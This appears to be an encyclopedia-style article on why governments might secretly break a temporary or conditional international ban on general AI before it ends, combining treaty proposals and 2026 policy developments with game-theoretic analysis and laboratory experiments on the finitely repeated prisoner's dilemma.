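# Defection before the end of a temporary or conditional ban on general AI

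## How temporary and conditional bans on general AI are meant to end

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. The term also covers superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and politicians have asked governments or companies to stop developing general AI. They mainly fear that nobody could control it, though many also worry about misuse, mass unemployment and the power it would give its owners. Most of the bans they propose are meant to end. A temporary ban ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. A conditional ban ends when the parties, or a body they appoint, decide that a condition has been met, such as scientific agreement on a safe way to build the technology. In both cases, the restart is the moment when development becomes lawful again.

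Suppose the United States and China have both stopped developing general AI, and both know the ban will lift in twelve months. Development will then resume as a race, and the side with the better models and methods on the first day will have a head start, measured in months of development. Officials in Washington have to ask whether Chinese laboratories have really stopped. A small secret American project would put the United States ahead when the ban lifts if they have, and keep it from falling behind if they haven't. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington, and each side knows the other can.

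Defection means breaking the ban, openly or in secret, while it is in force. In this case it looks attractive to each government whatever the other does. The chance of getting caught and the danger that led them to stop may be enough to deter both governments for years. It is less clear that these are enough in the last months, or that they still work earlier on, once each side expects the other's commitment to weaken near the end.

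Nearly every proposal uses the terms "alignment" and "compute". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue its makers' aims, and to keep doing so once it is capable enough to resist correction. It is an unsolved problem, and most halts are meant to allow time to solve it. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a system, and it matters to a ban because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

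A fixed limit on operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues report that, in the past, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. If that trend continued, a system that needs 10^26 operations when the ban starts would fit under the 10^24 limit a little over four years later. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

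### The ways a ban can end

Authors have written far more about how a halt would work than about how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is an exception, and goes through the possible endings one by one.

The simplest way to end a ban is to set a date. States agree on, say, five years, then meet to vote on an extension. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and other treaties offer good precedent. But the date isn't tied to the danger, and alignment may be no further along by then. Finke adds that developers who felt sure the states would not renew the ban could spend the final part of it preparing for a larger effort. The states might then have to widen the ban to cover these preparations, which would make it harder to enforce.

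A condition instead ties the ban's ending to the danger. Finke calls a test a relaxation condition if meeting it loosens the limits, and a termination condition if meeting it ends the agreement for good. When the ban is a limit on compute, the two differ only in degree, since raising the limit far enough amounts to abolishing it. Finke expects a series of gradual increases rather than a single day on which everything becomes legal. The candidate tests range from expert consensus to an absence of serious accidents, and most need someone to judge whether they have been met.

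That judge may be a standing body or a conference of the states themselves, in which case the ban ends by review. Finke recommends a mixture, in which development stays limited for five years while a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the states cannot agree on those conditions by the deadline, they may add two years or let the agreement lapse. A government that expected the talks to fail would read this as a five-year ban.

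Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, also allows states to end a ban at any time if all the parties consent, whatever the ban's text says. A single state may leave on its own if the agreement has a withdrawal clause. Finke proposes that such a clause require four months' notice.

Defection depends on how far ahead a party can see the restart coming. If the ban ends on a fixed date, everyone knows the date from the first day. If it ends when a condition is met, the parties can see the end coming only as the research advances, and one side may see it sooner than the other. Neither side can surprise the other with a joint decision, because each has a veto, but when a party withdraws, the others have only the notice period as warning.

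### What the main proposals provide

The best-known proposal for a temporary halt is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no laboratory paused, and argues that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. If that is right, the letter is poor evidence about end dates, because the pause never began.

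Companies that make such a deal among themselves may also run into antitrust law. Felstead describes a small-scale conditional ban, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its rivals stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. Under American antitrust law, a formal agreement between competitors to hold back products may be illegal in itself, and the commitments and penalties needed to enforce the pause would also prove in court that the agreement existed. A law requiring the companies to stop would largely remove this problem, and the more ambitious proposals do rely on governments.

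In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new one-sentence statement, which appears in full in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this is "not a call for a temporary pause" like the one in 2023. The ban is still conditional, though unusually strict. Because the two conditions are a minimum, the signatories do not promise a restart even when both are met, and they do not name anyone to decide whether they have been.

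Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft agreement the following month to show what such a prohibition could look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The halt could last for decades and would end when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible signs of that, including a record of solved alignment problems that goes back years. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk a great deal but might also fall short. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather have an agreement that can run long and let leaders shorten it later.

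AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, comes closest to giving a timetable. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones, of which the forecasters think 98.5 per cent could be found. They then move the chips into data centres that each side may inspect. In the early 2030s, companies continue training stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as able as the most brilliant people, put those systems to work on alignment, and restart around 2040.

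Plan A therefore permits much general AI and halts only the last step, to superintelligence. Its date is also less fixed than the title suggests. By 2040 in the scenario, humans are very certain that their AI systems are aligned and have given them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so waiting longer is much less dangerous than before. Alexander writes that the restart follows soon afterwards only for the sake of the story, and that if the systems asked for time until 2100, they should have it. (He also gives the alignment work about ten years, which does not quite fit between the mid-2030s and 2040.) A government that signed up to Plan A would be under a conditional ban, with a widely known guess at when it would end.

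### Why most authors want an end

Finke observes that broad restrictions would forgo the benefits of AI, and that most proposals envisage an end to them for that reason. Alexander thinks holding back technology has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and Plan A appeals to him in large part because its slow path would still bring cures for cancer by 2035.

Alexander also makes an argument about safety. Advanced AI might help with dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political systems. Delaying it lowers the risk from AI but lets the risk from these other dangers accumulate, so the delay becomes too long once another year of waiting adds as much risk as it removes. Nobody can measure either quantity, and his own answer of decades, not centuries, is a guess.

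The other reason is that a long halt may not last. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as several arms control agreements have, and the race resumes. Another danger is a secret project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never find. The forecasters calculate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so a halt should have achieved its purpose by then. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can't be sure of finding every computer that could do it.

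Scher and colleagues want a longer halt, with an agreement that lasts as long as necessary, but they concede that this may not be practical. World leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that someone else's covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Leaving the end date out of the treaty may not avoid the problem of the last twelve months. If both governments believe that the halt will collapse within about fifteen years, they still have an end to prepare for. The main difference from a treaty with an end date is that neither government knows exactly when the end will come.

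### The case for a ban without an end

Some people want a ban to be permanent. According to Finke, the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks humanity should never build AI beyond certain levels of capability, which implies that an agreement should contain no condition for relaxing its limits. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

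Readers debated the same point in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One wanted a blanket ban on creating and deploying new models. This reader put the chance of extinction, or at least of losing any real control over the future, at 98 per cent if the major laboratories keep advancing roughly as they do now, and thought that regulating the research while it continues would hardly lower that figure. Another thought alignment might be so far off that nobody should plan on building superintelligence within a few decades. The project's alternatives include a longer halt, called Plan S, and one of the forecasters replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

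A permanent ban removes one reason to cheat, because a head start is useless if development never restarts. It does not remove the simpler temptation to build the forbidden system in secret and use the power it gives.

It is also doubtful that any ban can be endless in the sense required. Congress can repeal a permanent statute. The parties to a treaty without an end clause can dissolve it by consent, and Article 62 of the Vienna Convention gives them narrow grounds for leaving after a fundamental change of circumstances that they did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

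Governments change their minds about AI quickly, and Finke expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. In the case he considers, no signatory can switch off another's chips and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, so a government that felt trapped might break the rules. This seems to be the strongest objection to a permanent ban. Such a ban removes one motive for defection among its members, but it probably has fewer members.

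### Where policy stood in December 2026

No ban on general AI is in force in December 2026, but the idea of a temporary one has moved from open letters into the plans of at least one leading developer. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Quartz reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic expects it would pause if the other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify.

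Favaro and Clark also wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They described the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. They did not connect the two points, but how much that lead is worth depends partly on what lifts the pause and when.

Governments have gone less far. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel with China for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on what both leaders agreed to call "super intelligence". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the next exchange was due by November. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, immediately added that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

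Domestically, the administration prefers voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Campaigners want much more. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

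In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Yet he also wants the industry to slow down, and has outlined a law that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can build its own successors.

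## Why a known end date can undo cooperation from the start

Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied the problem of a ban's last twelve months mostly through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In the game, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if both keep quiet. Two governments under a ban are in the same position if each would gain by breaking it and both would lose from a race.

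In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who meet only once will betray each other. If they expect to meet again, a suspect who betrays the other may lose their cooperation later, and that can be enough to keep both quiet. A ban that runs for years is a repeated game of this kind, which should help it last. But a known end date can cancel that advantage even before the final year.

### The payoffs

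In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns payoffs to two AI powers that have agreed to pause. The highest payoff goes to a government that achieves a breakout, meaning a secret defection that gains a lasting advantage before the rival can respond.

| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the ban | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (left behind) |
| Government breaks the ban | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (mutual race) |

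Gan builds these numbers from assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the two powers share equally unless one of them wins outright. Developing AI costs more than pausing, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 per cent when neither side advances to 20 per cent when one does and 40 per cent when both do. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The argument about end dates depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

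In Gan's model, the numbers are the final payoffs from a single round of decisions. The example below instead uses them as each government's yearly payoff during a three-year ban.

### Working back from the last year

Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first. In year three, neither government has future benefits from the ban to lose. Each gets more by breaking the ban, whether its rival keeps it (3.2 instead of 2.5) or breaks it (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both governments therefore break the ban, and each gets 1.0.

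Both governments can foresee this in year two. Whatever a government does that year, it will get 1.0 in year three, and adding 1.0 to every option doesn't change which is best. The same holds in year one, when the two years of racing to come add 2.0 to every option.

| Total payoff from this year to the end | Rival keeps the ban this year: keep / break | Rival breaks the ban this year: keep / break |
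|---|---|---|
| Year three | 2.5 / 3.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 |
| Year two | 3.5 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 2.0 |
| Year one | 4.5 / 5.2 | 2.6 / 3.0 |

The ban fails on its first day. Each government collects 3.0 over the three years, when both could have had 7.5.

A government would normally keep the ban this year for fear that its rival would retaliate next year. But if the rival is going to race in year three anyway, it can't deter defection in year two by threatening to race, or reward compliance by promising restraint. Expected defection in year three therefore leads to defection in year two, and this backward spread is known as unraveling.

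The same step works for a ban of any length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, when both players know exactly how many rounds they will play, defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player gains by changing only its own plan. It is subgame-perfect if this holds from every point the game could reach, even those the players never reach. This rules out bluffs, because a threat has to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

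The economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced that test, illustrated it in 1978 with the chain-store paradox. A chain has a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market, which is better for the chain in that town. The chain would like to fight the first few newcomers to scare off the rest. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare, so it will share. Everyone can foresee that, so a price war in the nineteenth town would scare nobody, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. If the competitors believed that the chain would always fight, they would stay out and nobody would have a reason to change course, but they would be believing a threat that the chain would have no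 reason to carry out.

A government that vows to answer any violation by restarting its own programme is in the same position as the store in the chain-store paradox. The vow deters nobody in the last year of the ban, because the government will restart its programme that year whatever its rival does.

Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but would not have acted on it. In the chain's place, he wrote, he would fight the early entrants. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in a 1957 textbook discussion of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had also expected more cooperation than the logic allows. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reported experiments with enough cooperation to support their conjecture. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, likewise note that the theory prescribes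 defection in every period but people in laboratories do something else. The induction is therefore valid, but real players may not meet its premises.

### When there is always another year

If the ban has no last year, keeping it can be the better choice. Suppose each government keeps the ban as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks it. A government that breaks the ban gains an extra 0.7 this year but loses 1.5 every year after that, the difference between mutual restraint and a mutual race. A government that cares about next year even half as much as this year does better to keep the ban.

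In game theory, the folk theorem shows that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation when the number of rounds is infinite or unknown. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the theorem to governments. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Racing from the first day is also an equilibrium of the endless game, as are many mixtures of racing and cooperating.

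No treaty lasts forever, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out in 1983 that cooperation can unravel even if the players don't know which round is the last, as long as they share a known upper limit on the number of rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who know they will never do business more than a trillion times. Both would cheat if they reached the trillionth sale, so they have no reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to today's sale.

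Hardly anyone reasons like this, and the example mainly shows how much the argument requires. For the induction to start from a date that the two might really reach, both must work out when their future dealings become too unlikely to be worth protecting, and each must be sure that the other has arrived at the same date. A treaty that ends "no later than 2040" gives both governments a shared date without any calculation. If they only expect a ban to collapse some day, they have no such date, so the argument should apply less strongly.

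### What the induction requires

For the ban to fail in its first year, several things have to be true together.

- Both governments know when the ban ends, and each knows that the other knows.
- Both are rational, and this is common knowledge: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. They must go on believing it even after years in which the rival kept the ban when the theory said it wouldn't. Small doubts on this point can make restraint worthwhile for a time.
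- Every year really is a prisoner's dilemma, so that breaking the ban pays best whether the rival keeps it or not.
- Only one thing can happen after the end. If good conduct under the ban could earn a managed joint release instead of a race, the last year would have consequences.
- No penalty outlives the ban. In the example a government gains at most 0.7 by defecting in year three, so a sanction worth 0.8 that was sure to follow would deter it. With the last year safe, there would be no defection to work back from.

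A treaty with a fixed date comes close to meeting the condition that both sides know when cooperation will end. The assumption that no penalties will follow is harder to accept, since the United States and China would still trade and negotiate after a restart and could penalize each other then, unless one had become too powerful to punish. People who write about AI disagree most about the payoffs.

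### Governments that would rather not build it

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a ban on superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a missile, which damages the enemy, a superintelligence that nobody can control threatens the country that built it as much as any other, so a government that fears this enough has a selfish reason to stop developing one.

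In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to build general AI first, but if it does, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses is slower, but it avoids that risk and may still be first. They then ask how bad losing control must be, relative to how good a safe victory is, for pausing to be the better choice.

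For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state does best to pause as long as its rival pauses too. That ratio must reach about 8.9 before a state does best to pause even while its rival races.

Above 8.9, each government keeps the ban in the last year out of self-interest, so neither expects the other to defect and cooperation does not unravel. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the last year has two stable outcomes, in which both governments keep the ban or both break it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Backward induction no longer rules out cooperation, but governments that distrust each other may still break the ban.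 Below 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

If the loser of a safe race still got 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A pause is harder to sustain when one state is ahead. If the leader is far enough ahead to win 73 per cent of the time at equal effort, its threshold for respecting a mutual pause is 0.4, but the other state's is 2.8, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

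Other models have a similar threshold. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost of a catastrophe, and a game with two stable outcomes if it doesn't. A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expresses the threshold as a probability. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 10 per cent. In the three-year example, Gan assumes that a lone breakout carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If that risk rose above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, mutual restraint would be worth more than breakout.

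The case for a stag hunt is fairly strong, but the claim that a frightened government would stop whatever its rival does is much weaker. Roussel and colleagues reach that claim only because, in their model, a state that pauses alone can still win. Against an equal rival it wins about 18 per cent of the time, and the world then gets a safe system instead of a risky one. A government that had truly stopped would never win. Because the danger in the model depends only on the winner's precautions, stopping would prevent no catastrophe and would let the rival win.

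*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from that harsher assumption. Under it, a government that knows its rival is building should build too, unless disaster is certain. In a reply to a reader, the author allows one exception. If the loser's system could also escape control, a second racer would add to the danger, and staying out could be the best response. Whether governments would ever stop alone depends largely on whether the loser's system could escape control, which nobody can settle in advance.

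In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, Roussel and colleagues accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. But those powers have not signed a ban, and two governments that had would presumably fear racing more.

Governments might also be more ambitious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, argued in 2024 that governments that understand how dangerous this technology is will also understand that economic and military dominance is at stake. In the model, the prize then grows along with the potential loss, and the thresholds depend on the ratio between them. This seems right but incomplete, because extinction is a larger loss than most prizes could offset, at least for a government that takes the possibility literally.

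The objection most relevant to end dates is that fear of catastrophe may fade before the ban ends. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but they expect that in a longer game pausing would stay rational only until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of the rival. If alignment research succeeds during the ban, the danger falls, and each government has a weaker selfish reason not to build. Suppose again that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. A government that puts the risk at 15 per cent expects to lose by building alone, but it expects to gain once its estimate falls to 5 per cent. The prisoner's dilemma could therefore return just before the ban ends.

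Even so, the whole ban need not unravel. Backward induction extends defection from the end date only through the years in which a government would gain by breaking the ban. Once it reaches a year in which both governments still fear the technology more than they want it, mutual restraint is stable again, whatever they expect to happen later. A ban that began in great fear and ended in confidence would therefore be at risk only in its last stretch.

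### If winning ends the game

In the three-year example, a government that falls behind in year one can race on equal terms in year two. Many people who doubt that any ban could hold would reject that assumption, because whoever builds superintelligence first may be able to dominate everyone else, or prevent them from ever building their own, so that nobody could retaliate. If so, either government could make the last move at any time, even under a ban without an end date.

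*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and two countries that both have them hold back for fear of retaliation. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. The folk theorem relies on punishment in later rounds, so if one successful defection settles the outcome permanently, the defector never suffers the loss of 1.5 a year that should have deterred it.

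This objection is stronger than the one about end dates because it also applies to permanent bans, and it holds even when victory is uncertain. Suppose a breakout either succeeds and brings a lasting advantage worth 3.2 a year, or fails and leads to a lasting race worth 1.0 a year. A government should then attempt it only if the chance of success is better than 68 per cent. Equivalently, Gan finds that a chance of about 32 per cent that the rival discovers the project in time is enough to deter it. But 3.2 is a low value for permanent supremacy. If success were worth 10, a 17 per cent chance of it would justify the attempt.

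A secret project to build general AI can succeed only if it stays hidden until it is too late for the rival to respond. If inspectors could always find it before then, it would have no chance of success, and the size of the prize would not matter.

A country that gets ahead by cheating does not always win. In one of Gan's simulations, a country six months behind breaks a 36-month pause on the first day, while the leader notices nothing and waits out the full term. The cheat overtakes the leader's frozen systems after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The leader wins because Gan assumes that the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so the result gives little reassurance to two countries of equal ability. It also doesn't help if the temporary lead is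 enough to do lasting harm.

Abraham and colleagues build the ending into their model. Two countries choose in each round between a steady pace and an accelerated one. General AI may arrive in any round, which ends the game, and until then both collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI. If countries commit to one pace for the whole game, a shared steady pace is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

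Here p is the chance that a round passes without general AI, A and B are the payoffs from getting it first and second, and x is the chance that a steady country beats an accelerating one. The loss from the catastrophic risk that acceleration brings is c. If its rival stays steady, a country earns C from ordinary AI in a round at a steady pace and F at an accelerated pace.

The part in square brackets is the net gain from having accelerated if general AI arrives. If that gain is 2 and the chance of arrival in each round is 50 per cent, the steady pace has to earn 2 more per round than the accelerated one to be worth keeping. If the chance is only 10 per cent, an extra 0.22 is enough. Restraint can therefore survive in a game that somebody will eventually win, provided that the win is probably far off.

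The result applies only partly to a ban. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of general AI arriving is the same whatever the countries do, whereas under a ban it should be close to zero until someone cheats. Whether cheating is worthwhile then depends on how quickly a cheat could build general AI. If a secret project on hidden chips would take more than a decade, as the AI Futures Project estimates, cheating would be a poor bet. It would be a good bet if the project needed only six months, unless the government behind it feared the AI it was building.

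The end date matters more to a government that could not finish building general AI in secret. A half-finished project is mostly a liability under a permanent ban, but it becomes a head start if the ban lifts next spring.

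## How far cooperation unravels in theory and in experiments

In experiments with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, most players cooperate for much of the game and defect near the end. Game theorists have tried since the early 1980s to explain why cooperation doesn't unravel further. Three of their explanations matter for a ban, and each drops a different premise of the backward induction argument: that both players are certain to be selfish, that they pursue every gain, however small, or that they share exact knowledge of when the game ends.

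### A rival who might be sincere

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assumed that one player sees a small chance that the other is playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is actually selfish, they now have a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked betrayal would reveal that they are selfish. After the first such betrayal, both players know that neither is playing tit-for-tat, and they betray each other until the end.

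Suppose that in the three-year ban from the last section, with the same yearly payoffs, the American government sees a 40 per cent chance that the Chinese government plays tit-for-tat and a 60 per cent chance that it is selfish. A selfish Chinese government that breaks the ban at once gets 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 in each of the two years of racing that follow, a total of 5.2. If it keeps the ban for a year and breaks it in year two, while the Americans are still keeping it, it gets 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, a total of 6.7. If it waits until year three, when the Americans will break the ban too, it gets only 6.0. It therefore plans to cheat in year two.

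The Americans can work this out, and their best plan is still to keep the ban for two years. That plan gives them an average payoff of about 5.7, compared with 5.2 if they race from the first day. The ban is now certain to survive its first year, and it fails in the second only if the Chinese government is selfish.

A 40 per cent chance is large, but longer games need a smaller one, because a good reputation is worth more when more rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues proved that there is a maximum number of rounds with any betrayal. It depends on the chance of tit-for-tat and on the payoffs, rising with the temptation to betray, but not on the length of the game. Once a game is longer than this maximum, extra rounds add cooperation.

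The ceiling on the number of rounds with betrayal can also be very high. With the payoffs used here and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, the formula from Kreps and colleagues rules out betrayal only while more than 43 rounds remain, and even then only if the players avoid equilibria that are worse for both. If a round is a month, cooperation is not guaranteed in the last three and a half years of any ban. Kreps and colleagues warn that the ceiling is too pessimistic. In one of their examples, it allows for betrayal in the last ten rounds when only the final one is really at risk.

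Cooperation can last even when the only doubt is about what one side knows. Suppose the Chinese government is selfish and the Americans know it, but the Chinese aren't sure that the Americans know. The Chinese government will keep pretending to play tit-for-tat, and the Americans will pretend to believe it, because both benefit. Two governments that each privately expect a race could keep a ban for years this way.

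Kreps and colleagues also considered a case closer to the frightened governments of the last section, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to a successful betrayal. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is betrayal from the start, and the players need some reason to expect cooperation. If everyone knows that one government would prefer a breakout to mutual restraint, the only equilibrium is betrayal throughout. A ban would thus gain little from one side's fear of the technology if the other side were openly eager to build it.

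### Gains too small to chase

In 1986 the economist Roy Radner instead kept both players selfish but assumed that they settle for a payoff close to the best available. Economists call the result an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, after the Greek letter for the small amount that players are willing to forgo.

Under a ten-year ban in which each government can discover and answer a violation within a month, a government that waits for its rival to cheat first gives up the 0.7 a year it could have gained by cheating and loses another 0.4 a year by being left behind, but only for that month. This totals about 0.09, compared with the 25 it gains from ten years of mutual restraint. A government that cheats a year before its rival would have loses about 1.4. A government that can't tell when its rival plans to cheat should therefore risk moving too late rather than too early. If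 an answer takes a year instead of a month, the loss from waiting rises to 1.1, which is harder to ignore.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how much the speed of response affects cooperation. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for games lasting 60 seconds, with a new partner each time. When the students could switch between cooperation and betrayal at any moment, the median pair cooperated for 89 per cent of the minute. Most students responded to a betrayal in well under a second, and most cooperation ended only in the last few seconds. When Friedman and Oprea divided the same minute into eight turns, the median fell to 25 per cent, and when they allowed only a single choice, it was zero. In further sessions with between two and 60 turns, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the turns got shorter.

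*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) identifies a weak point in Radner's argument. Radner measured the gain from a late betrayal as it looks at the start of the game, when it is far off and small compared with everything else, but a player who reaches the last round sees it at full size. In the paper's example, a final betrayal gains 1 point. If players will act on any gain of that size when it arrives, the only possible outcome is betrayal in every round. Radner also considered players who look at their average payoff over the remaining rounds. They would cooperate for most of the game, but not close to its end.

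The objection seems right for a treaty, because the leader who decides in the last year may not be the one who signed, and will compare 3.2 with 2.5, not 25.7 with 25. Approximate equilibrium gives leaders a good reason to keep a ban early on, but a much weaker one in its final months.

### Doubt about what the other side knows

Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, removed the commonly known last round that backward induction depends on. They told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five too low, and neither player knew whose number was correct.

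A player who hears "20" knows the game lasts either 20 rounds or 25. If it lasts 25, the opponent heard "25" and must allow for 30. A player who heard "30" would have to allow for 35, and so on. Both players know the game will end, but they have no common round from which to start the induction. Betrayal from the start is still an equilibrium, but so is cooperation until the second-last round, and many players did cooperate.

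In theory, far less doubt about the game's length is enough for cooperation. The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that cooperation is possible in a long game even if the players always know its length to within a few rounds and nearly always know it exactly. Each may also know that the other knows this, and so on through very many levels, as long as the chain stops somewhere. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players are never wrong by more than one round. Salmi (2024) obtained a similar result in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can last even if the two deadlines are almost certain to be close together.

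These results give little reason to expect cooperation to last under a ban whose text sets an end date. They also show only that cooperation is a possible equilibrium, and an equilibrium in which the parties defect still exists.

### What players do over many games

Selten and Stoecker had 35 people play 25 games of ten rounds each, against a different anonymous opponent every time. With experience, the players settled into cooperating until shortly before the end. Over the series, the round in which they planned to defect moved earlier. They seemed to be slowly learning backward induction.

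In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller directly tested the reputation model and found that it predicted behaviour well. But in their games the first betrayal came later as players gained experience. A 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and others supported the model less. As Friedman and Oprea recount, cooperation declined steadily over the rounds instead of dropping suddenly, and some players cooperated even in the last one. Cooper's team concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain this.

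Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, largely resolved the disagreement about whether experience makes players defect sooner. They pooled the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, then ran an experiment of their own at New York University, in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. They found that players learn two things, which have opposite effects on the averages.

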